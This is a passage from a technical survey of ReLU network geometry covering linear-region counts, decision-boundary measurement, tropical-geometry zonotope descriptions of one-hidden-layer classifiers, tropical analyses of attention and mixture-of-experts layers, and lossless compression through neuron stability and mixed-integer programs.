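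Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, used SplineCam to count regions on planes through three training images from different classes. An ordinary MNIST classifier had 12,817 regions, and one for Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images, had 78,178. Self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabeled images, generally had fewer. The counts are a poor guide to accuracy, although Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest region statistics as indicators of a network's quality. On MNIST, the self-supervised method MoCo had twice as many regions as SimCLR, another self-supervised method (8,731 against 4,297), but was much less accurate (66% against 84%).

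### How large a network can be

Because there are so many regions, it makes sense to divide the work among many processors. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) reports that running time grows linearly with the number of regions and that parallel computation is essential for anything beyond toy networks. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) give each processor its own part of the search. The regions of one layer contain the regions of the next, forming a tree, so a processor can work through one branch without consulting a shared queue. Yarbrough and colleagues report speeds over 150 times those of competing tools.

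Their program also allows any number of hyperplanes to pass through one point. They need this because they use the program to prove that control systems are stable. The proof requires a network whose output is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and many of such a network's cuts pass through the origin. One example with two inputs and eight neurons has 16 regions, as many as eight lines through one point would make, while eight lines in general position make 37. Enumerating the regions makes part of the proof easy. The output is affine on each region, so if it is positive at every corner of a bounded region, it is positive throughout.

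The largest network whose regions Gaines and Bi enumerated completely had five inputs, four layers of 16 neurons and about 5 million regions. Their computations took up to twelve hours on 32 processors. They stopped enumerating a house-price network with eight inputs and one layer of 128 neurons after 8 million regions. By the formula, that network has about 1.5 trillion regions, so they had covered about one in 190,000.

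Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, credit a parallel method by Yang and colleagues (2021) with finding all the regions of networks with thousands of neurons. This is plausible only for a small set of inputs on which most neurons never switch on or off, because a single layer of 1,000 neurons with five input dimensions has over 8 trillion regions in general position. Woods and colleagues also consider full enumeration generally infeasible even for small networks.

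### How the regions connect

Gaines and Bi study the connectivity graph, which has a node for every region and an edge between any two regions that share a face. A region has one neighbor per face, so the earlier bound of 2d on the average number of faces also applies to the average number of neighbors. Every face belongs to two regions, so this average is 2F/R for F faces and R regions, and the bound follows from showing that F is at most dR.

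We can bound the number of faces F in terms of the number of regions R by adding the neurons one at a time, in layer order. Suppose the newest neuron's cut consists of P pieces, which meet other cuts in Q places of dimension d − 2. Each piece splits one region in two, so the cut adds P regions. It also adds P + Q faces, because each piece is a new face and the cut splits an old face in two at each of the Q places. The cut is itself an arrangement of the same kind with one dimension fewer, so by induction Q is at most (d − 1)P. Each cut therefore adds at most dP faces along with its P regions, so F never exceeds dR.

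Three lines in general position divide the plane into seven regions. The lines cut each other into nine pieces, and each piece borders two regions, so a region has 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbors on average. The closed ring of six segments described earlier adds six regions and twelve pieces, which raises the average to 42/13, or about 3.2. The limit in the plane is 4. On the slices that Muthivhi and van Zyl examined, the polygons averaged about 3.5 edges. For a single layer with input dimension d, the average number of neighbors approaches 2d as the number of neurons grows.

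A second result bounds the graph's diameter, the largest number of faces crossed on a shortest route between two regions. In a network with layer widths m₁ and m₂, a straight line between two regions crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so these hyperplanes divide it into at most m₁ + 1 segments. The second-layer cuts are flat along each segment, so the segment crosses each of them at most once. This gives at most m₁ + (m₁ + 1)m₂ crossings, which is one less than (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1). Repeating the argument for ℓ layers of width at most m shows that the diameter is below (m + 1)^ℓ, whatever the number of inputs.

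In practice the diameter is far smaller than the bounds. For four inputs and layers of width 16, Gaines and Bi estimate it at about 41, 58 and 76 for two, three and four layers, while the bounds are 289, 4,913 and 83,521. With five inputs there are six to eight times as many regions, but the estimates are almost the same. The estimates are midpoints between a lower and an upper limit, and they seem to be too high. For one layer of 16 neurons, the estimate is 22.5, but the true diameter is 16, because two regions at opposite ends of the space lie on different sides of every hyperplane.

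Gaines and Bi recommend distance in this graph over the usual count of neurons whose states differ between two inputs. A path between the inputs may have to cross the bent boundary where a neuron changes state several times, but the count includes each neuron at most once.

### Measuring the boundary by sampling

No one can enumerate the regions of a full-sized image classifier, but researchers can locate points on its decision boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 test images from CIFAR-10. For each image, an optimizer searched for the shortest change that altered the predicted label. It then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until it had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. Each length is an upper bound on the true minimum, because the optimizer may miss a closer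 boundary point.

For every image, a change of length 0.5 in the 2-norm along any one of the first ten directions was enough to alter the label given by an ordinary ResNet-50. Under changes of the same length, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 65.4% for the first direction and 87.2% for the tenth, compared with 90.8% on unchanged images.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions within the space spanned by the directions they had found. This distance grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large, connected areas around an image rather than being rare isolated points. However, the average distances are probably too low because they left out boundary points with impossible pixel values. This excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network.

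They also measured the boundary's curvature. On a piecewise-linear network, the boundary is made of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero inside every piece and undefined at the folds. One workaround is to compare the boundary's direction at two points a small distance apart. In the three-neuron network, the boundary is perpendicular to (2, 1) on one ray and to (1, 2) on the other, and the angle between these vectors is about 0.64 radians. For two points at distance r from the bend, one on each ray, the turn per unit of length along the boundary is 0.64/(2r). This is 0.32 for r = 1 and 3.2 for r = 0.1, while two points on the same ray give 0. The result depends on the step size, so a curvature measured this way on a ReLU network means little unless the step size is stated.

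Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training new networks with ELU, an activation that equals t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 otherwise. They describe ELU as twice differentiable. Its second derivative does not exist at zero, but it exists everywhere else and is nonzero for negative t. These networks have curved boundaries, which were flatter after adversarial training and more curved along the directions in which the boundary was close than along random ones.

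These curvature results therefore describe ELU networks. Paiton and colleagues note that switching to ELU hardly changed accuracy, which makes similar large-scale bending likely in ReLU networks but does not prove it. The distances come from other, published models. The first design, ResNet-50, normally uses ReLU. The second, a WideResNet, comes from Gowal and colleagues (2020), who recommend the smooth Swish activation, so it is probably not piecewise-linear.

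*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) measures the volume of the decision boundary in ReLU networks. For inputs of dimension d, this "volume" is the boundary's size in d − 1 dimensions, such as its length in the plane or its area in space. For small ε, the points within distance ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's size. In the three-neuron network, the boundary has length 2 inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so the strip within 0.01 of it has an area of about 0.04. The bend changes the strip's area only by a multiple of ε². About 1.3% of random points in the circle fall in the strip, and one can estimate the boundary's length from that share.

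For each network, Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points and tested whether a quick attack could change the label within ε. The attack moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the slope of the training loss. If there are two classes and the point's linear region is large enough, this is the shortest move in the infinity-norm that changes the label. Otherwise the attack can miss the boundary, so the estimates are in principle lower bounds. The sampling error does not depend on the number of pixels, which makes the method practical for images.

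They then varied dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, and trained ten networks at each of six dropout rates. For convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was smallest at, or slightly below, the rate with the best test accuracy. Around boundary points between training images of different classes, the volume generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving, so the data don't fully support Burfitt and colleagues' description of volume as inversely proportional to accuracy. In fully connected networks, the pattern varied with the dataset and the training algorithm.

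## Describing a one-hidden-layer classifier by two zonotopes

Enumerating linear regions becomes impractical with more than a handful of inputs. A classifier with one hidden layer and two classes has a much shorter exact description, consisting of two polytopes that together determine the label of every input. Each polytope is built from at most one vector per hidden neuron. The description comes from tropical geometry, which studies maxima of affine functions. One method for pruning networks and another for attacking them are based on this description, although part of the published argument for the pruning method does not hold.

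### Max-plus algebra

Tropical algebra redefines the sum of two real numbers a and b as max(a, b) and their product as a + b. Tropical division is therefore ordinary subtraction, and the nth tropical power of x is n times x. Tropical multiplication still distributes over tropical addition, since a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c). Tropical subtraction does not exist, because taking a maximum cannot be undone. For example, if max(a, 5) = 5, then a could be any number up to 5.

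An ordinary polynomial is a sum of terms, each a constant times powers of the variables. With the new operations, this becomes a tropical polynomial, a maximum of finitely many affine functions:

max over i of (ci + si·x).

The slope vectors si serve as exponents, and their convex hull is the Newton polytope. The tropical hypersurface is the set of inputs where at least two terms attain the maximum. The function is affine near every other input, so the hypersurface consists of the points where the function's slope changes.

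For max(x1, x2, 0), the Newton polytope is the triangle with vertices (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The hypersurface consists of three rays from the origin, along (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each ray is perpendicular to one side of the triangle, and each of the three regions between the rays corresponds to the vertex that gives the function's slope there. This duality holds for every tropical polynomial whose constants ci are zero. In d dimensions, the (d − 1)-dimensional flat pieces of the hypersurface correspond to the edges of the Newton polytope.

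Adding two tropical polynomials in the ordinary sense adds every slope of one to every slope of the other, because max(a, b) + max(c, d) is the largest of a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d. The Newton polytope of the result is therefore the Minkowski sum of the two original polytopes, the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Taking the maximum of two tropical polynomials pools their terms, so the new polytope is the convex hull of the union of the original two.

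### A network as a difference of two tropical polynomials

A tropical polynomial is always convex, but most networks compute functions that are not, because multiplying by a negative weight turns a maximum into a minimum. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with integer weights compute exactly the differences F − G of two tropical polynomials, which are the tropical counterpart of fractions.

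Their proof builds F and G layer by layer. Suppose the outputs of one layer are Fj − Gj, and a neuron in the next layer has weights aj and bias b. Write t⁺ for max(t, 0) and t⁻ for max(−t, 0), so that t = t⁺ − t⁻. The neuron's pre-activation is then H − G, with

H = Σ (aj⁺ Fj + aj⁻ Gj) + b and G = Σ (aj⁺ Gj + aj⁻ Fj).

These sums contain only nonnegative multiples, so H and G are both tropical polynomials. The ReLU gives max(0, H − G) = max(H, G) − G, which is again a difference of two tropical polynomials.

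Integer weights keep the slopes whole numbers, like the exponents of ordinary polynomials. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a mild restriction, since one can approximate real weights by fractions and multiply through by a common denominator. Biases in later layers must then be multiplied by the product of the factors used up to that layer. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, call the condition "merely an artifact" of a distinction between two kinds of tropical function, and allow real slopes. Nothing below requires the weights to be integers.

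### The theorem and its proof

Take a network with one hidden layer, two classes and no biases. Let wj be the weight vector of hidden neuron j, and let uj and vj be the weights from that neuron to the scores f1 and f2. A zonotope is a Minkowski sum of line segments, and here each segment runs from the origin to a vector called a generator. Define two zonotopes:

- Z1 has the generators (uj⁺ + vj⁻) wj.
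- Z2 has the generators (vj⁺ + uj⁻) wj.

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues proved in *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2023) that the decision boundary lies inside a tropical hypersurface whose Newton polytope is the convex hull of Z1 and Z2. Their formulas shift both zonotopes by the same vector to keep all exponents nonnegative. We can drop this shift because it adds the same linear function to both sides of every comparison.

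Support functions make the proof short. The support function of a polytope Z maps each x to the largest inner product of x with a point of Z.

1. Split each output weight into its positive and negative parts and collect the terms of f1 − f2 by sign. This gives f1 − f2 = g1 − g2, where g1 = Σ (uj⁺ + vj⁻) max(0, wj·x) and g2 = Σ (vj⁺ + uj⁻) max(0, wj·x).
2. For c ≥ 0, the function c·max(0, w·x) is the support function of the segment from 0 to cw, since a linear function on a segment is largest at one of the ends. Support functions add when polytopes do, so g1 is the support function of Z1 and g2 is that of Z2.
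3. The maximum of g1 and g2 is the support function of the convex hull of Z1 and Z2. It is a tropical polynomial with that hull as its Newton polytope.
4. At a point x on the decision boundary, g1 = g2. Some vertex p of Z1 and some vertex q of Z2 then both attain the maximum. If p and q differ, two terms tie, so x is on the hypersurface.

Step 4 leaves an exception that the published theorem does not account for. If p and q are the same vertex and no other vertex ties with it, the scores agree in a neighborhood of x, and x is not on the hypersurface. For example, with f1 = max(0, x1) and f2 = max(0, x2), both scores are zero throughout the lower left quadrant, where the constant 0 is the only term that attains the maximum. Such a region of ties exists exactly when some vertex of the hull belongs to both zonotopes. The theorem holds if we exclude the interiors of these regions.

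For a given x, the vertex of Z1 that attains the maximum is the sum of the generators whose inner product with x is positive. These generators belong to the active neurons, and their sum is the slope of g1 in the linear region around x. Therefore, p − q is the slope of f1 − f2.

### The three-neuron network

The hidden weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two neurons feed only class 1 and the third feeds only class 2, all with weight 1. Z1 therefore has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) and is the unit square. Z2 has the single generator (−1, −1) and is the segment from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). The original formulas would shift both zonotopes by (1, 1).

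The hull of the two is a quadrilateral with vertices (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The origin belongs to both zonotopes but lies inside the hull, halfway between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so it never wins and there is no region of ties. Each edge gives one ray of the hypersurface, pointing outward at a right angle to the edge:

| Edge of the hull | Its ends come from | Ray | What happens on the ray |
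|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | Z1 and Z1 | along (1, 0) | h2 switches; f1 has a kink |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | Z1 and Z1 | along (0, 1) | h1 switches; f1 has a kink |
| (0, 1) to (−1, −1) | Z1 and Z2 | along (−2, 1) | f1 = f2 |
| (−1, −1) to (1, 0) | Z2 and Z1 | along (1, −2) | f1 = f2 |

The last two rays are the decision boundary found earlier. On the other two rays, class 1 wins on both sides and only the slope of its score changes. Kinks in the losing score do not appear. For example, f2 has a kink along the line x1 + x2 = 0, but f1 is larger everywhere on that line except at the origin. (The published proof equates the hypersurface with the boundary plus all the kinks of both functions, which is too much, but the theorem does not depend on this.)

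The edge from (−1, −1) to (1, 0) is the vector (2, 1), which is also the gradient of f1 − f2 near that part of the boundary. Its length, √5, is the divisor in the earlier calculation of the distance from (2, −3) to the boundary.

If we remove h3, Z2 shrinks to the origin and the hull becomes the unit square. The origin is then a vertex of the hull that belongs to both zonotopes, which is why removing h3 creates a quadrant of inputs where the two classes tie.

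### The hull alone does not determine the boundary

On pruning, Alfarra and colleagues argue that keeping the hull keeps the hypersurface, "and thus the decision boundaries themselves". Keeping the hull does keep the hypersurface, but it doesn't guarantee the same decision boundary. The boundary is only part of the hypersurface, and two networks with the same hypersurface can have different parts of it as their boundaries.

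A counterexample, which is not from their paper, needs two inputs and four hidden neurons. Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), both of these classifiers are ReLU networks without biases:

- Network A has f1 = 2|x1| and f2 = 2|x2|.
- Network B has f1 = |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| and f2 = 0.

In network A, Z1 is the segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), and Z2 is the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). Their hull is the diamond with vertices (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). In network B, the generators of Z1 are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which produce the same diamond, and Z2 is the origin, which lies inside it, so the hull is the same. Both networks therefore have the same hypersurface, consisting of the two diagonals, and the same winning score, 2·max(|x1|, |x2|). But the decision boundary of network A is the two diagonals, while network B assigns every input except the origin to class 1.

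Brandenburg and colleagues supply the missing information by giving each vertex a sign, plus if it comes from the first function in the difference and minus if it comes from the second. The decision boundary consists exactly of the pieces of the hypersurface that are dual to edges with one plus end and one minus end. Regions of ties again need separate treatment. The signs belong to terms, not weights. For example, a negative weight into f1 contributes to Z2, so it ends up on the minus side. In network A the signs alternate around the diamond, so all four edges produce boundary. In network B all four vertices are plus, so no edge produces boundary.

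Preserving each zonotope separately is enough to preserve the decision boundary. The first two steps of the proof show that f1 − f2 is the support function of Z1 minus that of Z2, so it stays the same if both zonotopes do. Every label and the margin between the two scores then stay the same too. Moving both zonotopes by the same vector also leaves f1 − f2 unchanged. In practice, the pruning method of Alfarra and colleagues compares the generators of each zonotope, so it is better founded than the argument about the hull suggests.

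The condition is stronger than necessary if only the labels matter. In the three-neuron network, we could replace h3 with its pre-activation, −x1 − x2. Z2 would shrink from a segment to the point (−1, −1), but the hull, its signs and every label would stay the same. The margins would change, for instance from 2 to 4 at (1, 1).

Different hulls can also give the same boundary. Adding max(0, x1) to both scores of the three-neuron network leaves f1 − f2 unchanged but stretches Z1 to a 2-by-1 rectangle, turns Z2 into a parallelogram and makes the hull a pentagon. Using only the difference uj − vj removes this redundancy. If the difference is positive, (uj − vj) wj goes into Z1, and if it is negative, (vj − uj) wj goes into Z2, so each neuron appears in at most one zonotope. A neuron with uj = 3 and vj = 1 then contributes 2wj to Z1 and nothing to Z2, whereas the theorem's formulas give 3wj and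 wj.

### Biases add one dimension

We can include a bias in the same description by appending it to the neuron's weight vector. The function max(0, w·x + b) is the support function of the segment from 0 to (w, b), evaluated at the point (x, 1). The zonotopes now lie in d + 1 dimensions, and a bias on a class score moves that class's zonotope up or down. Since the last coordinate of (x, 1) is always positive, only the upper side of the hull matters. Projecting the faces of this upper side back to d dimensions divides the Newton polytope into smaller polytopes, which Zhang and colleagues call the dual subdivision. The edges of the subdivision, including those in the interior, correspond to the pieces of the hypersurface, as the hull's edges do when there are no biases.

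Suppose h3 in the three-neuron network becomes max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). The vertex (−1, −1) rises to height 1 and the other three stay at height 0. The four raised points no longer lie in one plane, so the upper side has two triangular faces, which meet along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). This diagonal joins a minus vertex to a plus vertex, so it adds a piece to the decision boundary, the segment of x1 + x2 = 1/2 from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2). The two old rays now start at the ends of this segment instead of at the origin.

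The example contradicts a remark by Alfarra and colleagues that biases only translate the polytope and, in effect, the boundary. A hidden bias can create a boundary piece in a new direction, and it can also create ties. If the bias of h3 is −1 instead of 1, all three neurons are inactive on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and both scores are zero there.

Biases also make bounded decision regions possible. Without them, scaling an input by a positive number scales both scores by the same number, so every decision region is a union of cones from the origin. With f1 = h1 + h2 + h3 and a constant score f2 = 1, class 2 is a bounded region around the origin. Brandenburg and colleagues cite a proof that a single hidden layer of d + 1 neurons, as in this example, allows at most one bounded component. If no layer is wider than the number of inputs, all decision regions are unbounded.

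### More than two classes

For several classes, Alfarra and colleagues apply the theorem to each pair. The boundary between classes i and j has two zonotopes, each built from the positive weights into one class's score and the negative weights into the other's. Ten classes make 45 pairs and 90 zonotopes. Each is the Minkowski sum of a zonotope that depends only on i and one that depends only on j, so all 90 can be built from 20. A pairwise boundary can also include points where a third class scores higher than both i and j, and these points are not on the classifier's decision boundary.

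One zonotope per class is enough if we only need the labels. For each hidden neuron, we subtract the smallest of its K output weights, one per class, from all K. This subtracts the same function from every score, so the labels do not change, and it leaves every weight nonnegative. Each adjusted score is then the support function of a zonotope, and the label of x is the class whose zonotope extends farthest in the direction of x.

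### How many vertices the zonotopes have

A zonotope with p generators in d dimensions has at most

2 [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + ... + C(p − 1, d − 1)]

vertices, by a theorem of Gritzmann and Sturmfels (1993). With all three generators of the three-neuron network in one zonotope, the formula gives 2(1 + 2) = 6, which is a hexagon with one vertex for each of the six wedges. With biases, only the upper vertices in d + 1 dimensions count. Zhang and colleagues show that there are at most as many of them as there are regions made by p hyperplanes in general position.

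When the network has two inputs, the vertices are easy to list. Alfarra and colleagues drew the hull for a trained network with 40 hidden neurons, where each zonotope can have 80 vertices. The hull appeared to have only four because many others were too close together to distinguish. For images, listing vertices is as infeasible as listing regions, since 100 generators in 784 dimensions can produce 2¹⁰⁰ vertices. Any practical use of the theorem therefore has to work with the generators. There are only 100 of them per zonotope, and evaluating a support function takes no more computation than running the network.

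The vertex counts also limit how many connected parts a decision region can have. Where g1 equals a single linear function, the set on which it exceeds g2 is convex, because g2 is convex. Each vertex of Z1 therefore accounts for at most one connected part of class 1, and likewise for Z2 and class 2. Zhang and colleagues prove this bound for networks of any depth, in terms of the linear regions of the two tropical polynomials. Network A reaches the bound, since each of its zonotopes has two vertices and each class consists of two opposite wedges.

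### Why depth breaks the simple picture

In a deeper network, the boundary still lies inside a tropical hypersurface, but the polytopes are no longer zonotopes. Suppose f1 − f2 from the three-neuron network feeds a ReLU in a second hidden layer. The ReLU outputs max(f1, f2) − f2, and the Newton polytope of max(f1, f2) is the quadrilateral found above. Every zonotope is symmetric about its center, because replacing each generator's multiplier t by 1 − t reflects a point through the center. The quadrilateral lacks this symmetry, so no list of generators can describe it. A third layer would form Minkowski sums of polytopes like this one and take convex hulls of the results, and later layers would repeat these steps.

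The number of terms grows even faster. Brandenburg and colleagues bound the number in the second tropical polynomial by 2 to the power d₁ for one hidden layer of width d₁, and by 2 to the power 2d₁d₂ + d₂ for two hidden layers. (Their networks also apply a ReLU to the output, which doubles the number of terms in the first polynomial.) With layers of width 16, adding the second layer raises the bound from 2¹⁶ to 2⁵²⁸. The two-layer network has only 32 hidden neurons, and so at most 2³² activation patterns, which means that most of these terms come from the construction rather than the function. Brandenburg and colleagues describe their decomposition as far from minimal for most functions. Many pairs of tropical polynomials have the same difference, so a smaller pair may exist, but it cannot be read directly from the weights.

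### Transformers and mixture-of-experts models

Two papers from 2026 extend the tropical approach to components of large language models. Both count regions under simplifying assumptions but do not describe the boundary between labels.

Su and Liu (2026) study attention in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*. Given a query vector q, an attention head returns a weighted average of the value vectors of N tokens. Token j's weight is proportional to exp(q·kj/τ), where kj is its key vector and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the token with the largest q·kj. This maximum, max over j of q·kj, is a tropical polynomial in q, and its Newton polytope is the convex hull of the keys. A token whose key lies inside the hull can tie for the largest q·kj but never attain it alone.

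The queries that have their largest inner product with a given token's key form a cell of a power diagram, which divides space by squared distance with a correction for each site. This follows from the identity ‖q − kj‖² − ‖kj‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·kj. Since ‖q‖² is the same for all tokens, the key with the largest inner product has the smallest corrected distance. If all keys have the same length, this is the nearest key.

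With H heads and N tokens, each combination of winners corresponds to a vertex of the Minkowski sum of the heads' polytopes, so there are at most N to the power H combinations. For 512 tokens, one head has at most 512 cells and eight heads have at most 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations, though a trained model may have fewer. For L transformer blocks with internal dimension D, Su and Liu prove that the maximum number of regions grows as N to the power L·min(H, D − 1), and they construct weights that achieve this growth.

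These results hold for a single query that varies while the keys stay fixed. In real self-attention the keys also depend on the input, so the inequalities between scores become quadratic. The model also has zero temperature, ReLU feed-forward layers and no LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The upper bound assumes that no switching boundary fills an entire region.

Su and Liu bound the error from the zero-temperature assumption for a single head. If the highest score exceeds all others by at least δ, the output differs from the highest-scoring token's value vector by at most (N − 1)·exp(−δ/τ) times the largest distance between that vector and another token's. For 512 tokens and τ = 1, reducing this factor to 1% requires a δ of about 10.8, so the highest-scoring token must have at least 50,000 times the weight of any other. The bound is therefore useful only for heads that concentrate on one token.

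In *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) analyze mixture-of-experts layers. In such a layer, a router scores N small networks, called experts, and runs only the k with the highest scores. The sum of the k highest scores is the largest total score of any set of k experts, so it is a tropical polynomial in the scores with C(N, k) terms, one for each set. For two experts out of eight, there are 28 terms. The polynomial's Newton polytope is a hypersimplex, the convex hull of all vectors with k ones and N − k zeros. For two experts out of four, this is an octahedron.

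From this, Su and colleagues derive that the maximum number of linear regions grows as C(N, k)·(kM)ᵈ, where M is the number of hidden neurons in each expert and d is the number of inputs. The factor C(N, k) applies only if every selection of k experts can occur, which depends on d. With one input and eight experts, the scores are eight lines, which cross at most 28 times and so allow at most 29 rankings, fewer than the 70 ways to choose four experts. With at least N − 1 inputs, a router can produce every selection, and large language models easily meet this condition.

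The analysis assumes affine router scores and ReLU experts, and it covers only which experts the router selects. In practice, a layer also multiplies each selected expert's output by a softmax weight that varies with the input. These weights leave the boundaries between selections flat, but the function between them is no longer affine, so the formula does not give the number of linear regions in such a layer.

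## Removing neurons without changing any output

Deleting a hidden neuron usually changes a classifier's scores for some inputs, but the classifier rarely has to handle every possible input. Pixel values, for example, lie between 0 and 1. If a neuron is always on or always off within the permitted domain, it is linear there, and we can remove it or combine it with others without changing any score. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) presents an algorithm called LEO based on this fact. The goal is local equivalence, which means that the original and smaller networks have identical outputs for every input in the domain, so the smaller network needs no retraining.

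A neuron is stable if it never switches between inactive and active. It is stably inactive if its pre-activation is never above 0, and stably active if its pre-activation is never below 0.

### Deleting, merging and folding

In a layer with input x, neuron i has weights wi, bias bi and output hi. Neuron k of the next layer has bias ck and weight uki on hi.

A stably inactive neuron always outputs 0, so we can delete it along with every weight into and out of it. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero always outputs max(0, bi), so we can delete it too, after adding uki·max(0, bi) to each ck.

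A stably active neuron outputs wi·x + bi. Suppose wi is a linear combination of the weights of other stably active neurons in the layer, wi = Σ αj wj. Since wj·x = hj − bj,

hi = Σ αj hj + (bi − Σ αj bj).

We can therefore remove neuron i if we add αj uki to each ukj and uki (bi − Σ αj bj) to each ck. For example, neurons with pre-activations x1 + 1, x2 + 2 and x1 + x2 + 5 are always active when x1 and x2 are between 0 and 1. The third output is the sum of the first two plus 2. (LEO's published pseudocode has a plus sign before the last sum, which would give 8 instead of 2. The accompanying proof has the correct sign.)

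After merging, the number of stably active neurons left equals the rank of their weight matrix. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) contains a different construction, which can remove more. It requires inputs that are never negative, such as the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer. Together, the stably active neurons add a linear function Mr·x, plus a constant, to each of the K neurons in the next layer. Choose a nonnegative vector s that makes every entry of Mr + s nonnegative for all r. Then

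Mr·x = max(0, (Mr + s)·x) − max(0, s·x),

so K + 1 neurons can replace all the stably active ones. If the next layer holds the class scores and only the labels matter, K neurons are enough, because the last term is the same for every class.

If all neurons in a layer are stable, we can fold the layer into the next one. The next layer's new weights are W(l+1) D W(l) and its new bias is W(l+1) D b(l) + b(l+1), as in the affine map of a single linear region, except that the activation matrix D is the same on the whole domain. Code must compute the new bias before overwriting W(l+1). Folding always removes neurons but can add weights. For example, folding a 10-neuron layer between two 400-neuron layers replaces 8,000 weights with 160,000. If every neuron in a layer is stably inactive, the network's output is constant, and we can remove all the hidden layers.

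When only some neurons in a layer are stably active, *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) removes them by adding connections that pass their inputs directly to the next layer.

### The domain determines which neurons are stable

The three-neuron network shows how much depends on the domain:

| Neuron | Pre-activation on [0, 1] × [0, 1] | Pre-activation on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
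| h1 | 0 to 1, stably active | −1 to 1, not stable |
| h2 | 0 to 1, stably active | −1 to 1, not stable |
| h3 | −2 to 0, stably inactive | −2 to 2, not stable |

On the smaller square, we can delete h3 and fold the remaining neurons into the output layer, which leaves f1 = x1 + x2 and f2 = 0 with no hidden neurons. On the larger square, we cannot remove any neurons this way. On [0, 1] × [−1, 0], only h2 is stably inactive and only h1 is stably active, so deleting h2 leaves two neurons.

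The compressed network is not reliable outside its domain. For example, the original network assigns the point (2, −3) to class 1, but the compressed network assigns it to class 2 because its scores for the two classes are −1 and 0.

For the first layer, stability on a box is easy to check. When every input lies between 0 and 1, a neuron's largest possible pre-activation is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights, and its smallest is its bias plus the sum of its negative weights. Later layers are harder because their inputs depend on one another. Suppose the three-neuron network on the larger square feeds a second-layer neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 + h3 − 2.5. The sum of the three outputs is never more than 2, so the pre-activation is at most −0.5 and the neuron is stably inactive. Bounding each output separately would not show this, because the largest values of h1, h2 and h3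 are 1, 1 and 2, which give an upper limit of 1.5 even though the outputs cannot reach those values together.

### A ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, can take these dependencies into account. It optimizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a neuron with pre-activation y and output h, the encoding adds a variable r for max(0, −y) and a variable z for the neuron's state:

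- w·x + b = y = h − r
- 0 ≤ h ≤ Mz
- 0 ≤ r ≤ μ(1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

If z = 1, r must be 0, so h = y and y is not negative. If z = 0, h must be 0, so y = −r and y is not positive. The constants M and μ must be at least as large as h and r can become. Values that are too small exclude valid inputs and may make an unstable neuron appear stable, while values that are much too large make the program slower to solve.

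To test a neuron, we write these constraints for every neuron in the earlier layers, add the limits on the input, and solve two optimizations, one for the largest value of the neuron's pre-activation and one for the smallest. The neuron is stably inactive if the maximum is at most 0 and stably active if the minimum is at least 0. The solver can often stop early, since any upper bound below 0 proves that the neuron is stably inactive, and any input that gives a positive value disproves it. (Researchers use the same encoding to search for adversarial inputs.)

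Solvers get their bounds by first letting z take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then imply h/M + r/μ ≤ 1. In the example above, with the smallest valid constants, this gives h1 ≤ (x1 + 1)/2, h2 ≤ (x2 + 1)/2 and h3 ≤ (2 − x1 − x2)/2. These add up to h1 + h2 + h3 ≤ 2, so the solver can prove that the second-layer neuron is stable without trying any combination of states.

The solver usually also has to branch on the neurons' states. A neuron already known to be stable needs no binary variable, so testing the layers in order makes the later tests easier (*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, 2025). *SART* (2026) reformulates the problem to use fewer binary variables than there are unstable neurons. It also tightens the bounds by treating each intermediate layer in turn as if it were the last.

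### One search for all neurons

Two optimizations per neuron take a long time, and they repeat much of the same work. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced them with a single program. Their method, ISA, relies on the fact that two inputs are enough to show that a neuron is not stable, one that activates it and one that does not:

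1. Run the training set through the network. Let P be the set of neurons that were never active and Q the set that were never inactive.
2. Encode the whole network as a MILP. Ask for an input that activates as many neurons in P, and deactivates as many in Q, as possible.
3. Whenever the solver finds an input that does either, remove the neurons concerned from P or Q.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no input can change the state of any remaining neuron. Those left in P are stably inactive, and those left in Q are stably active.

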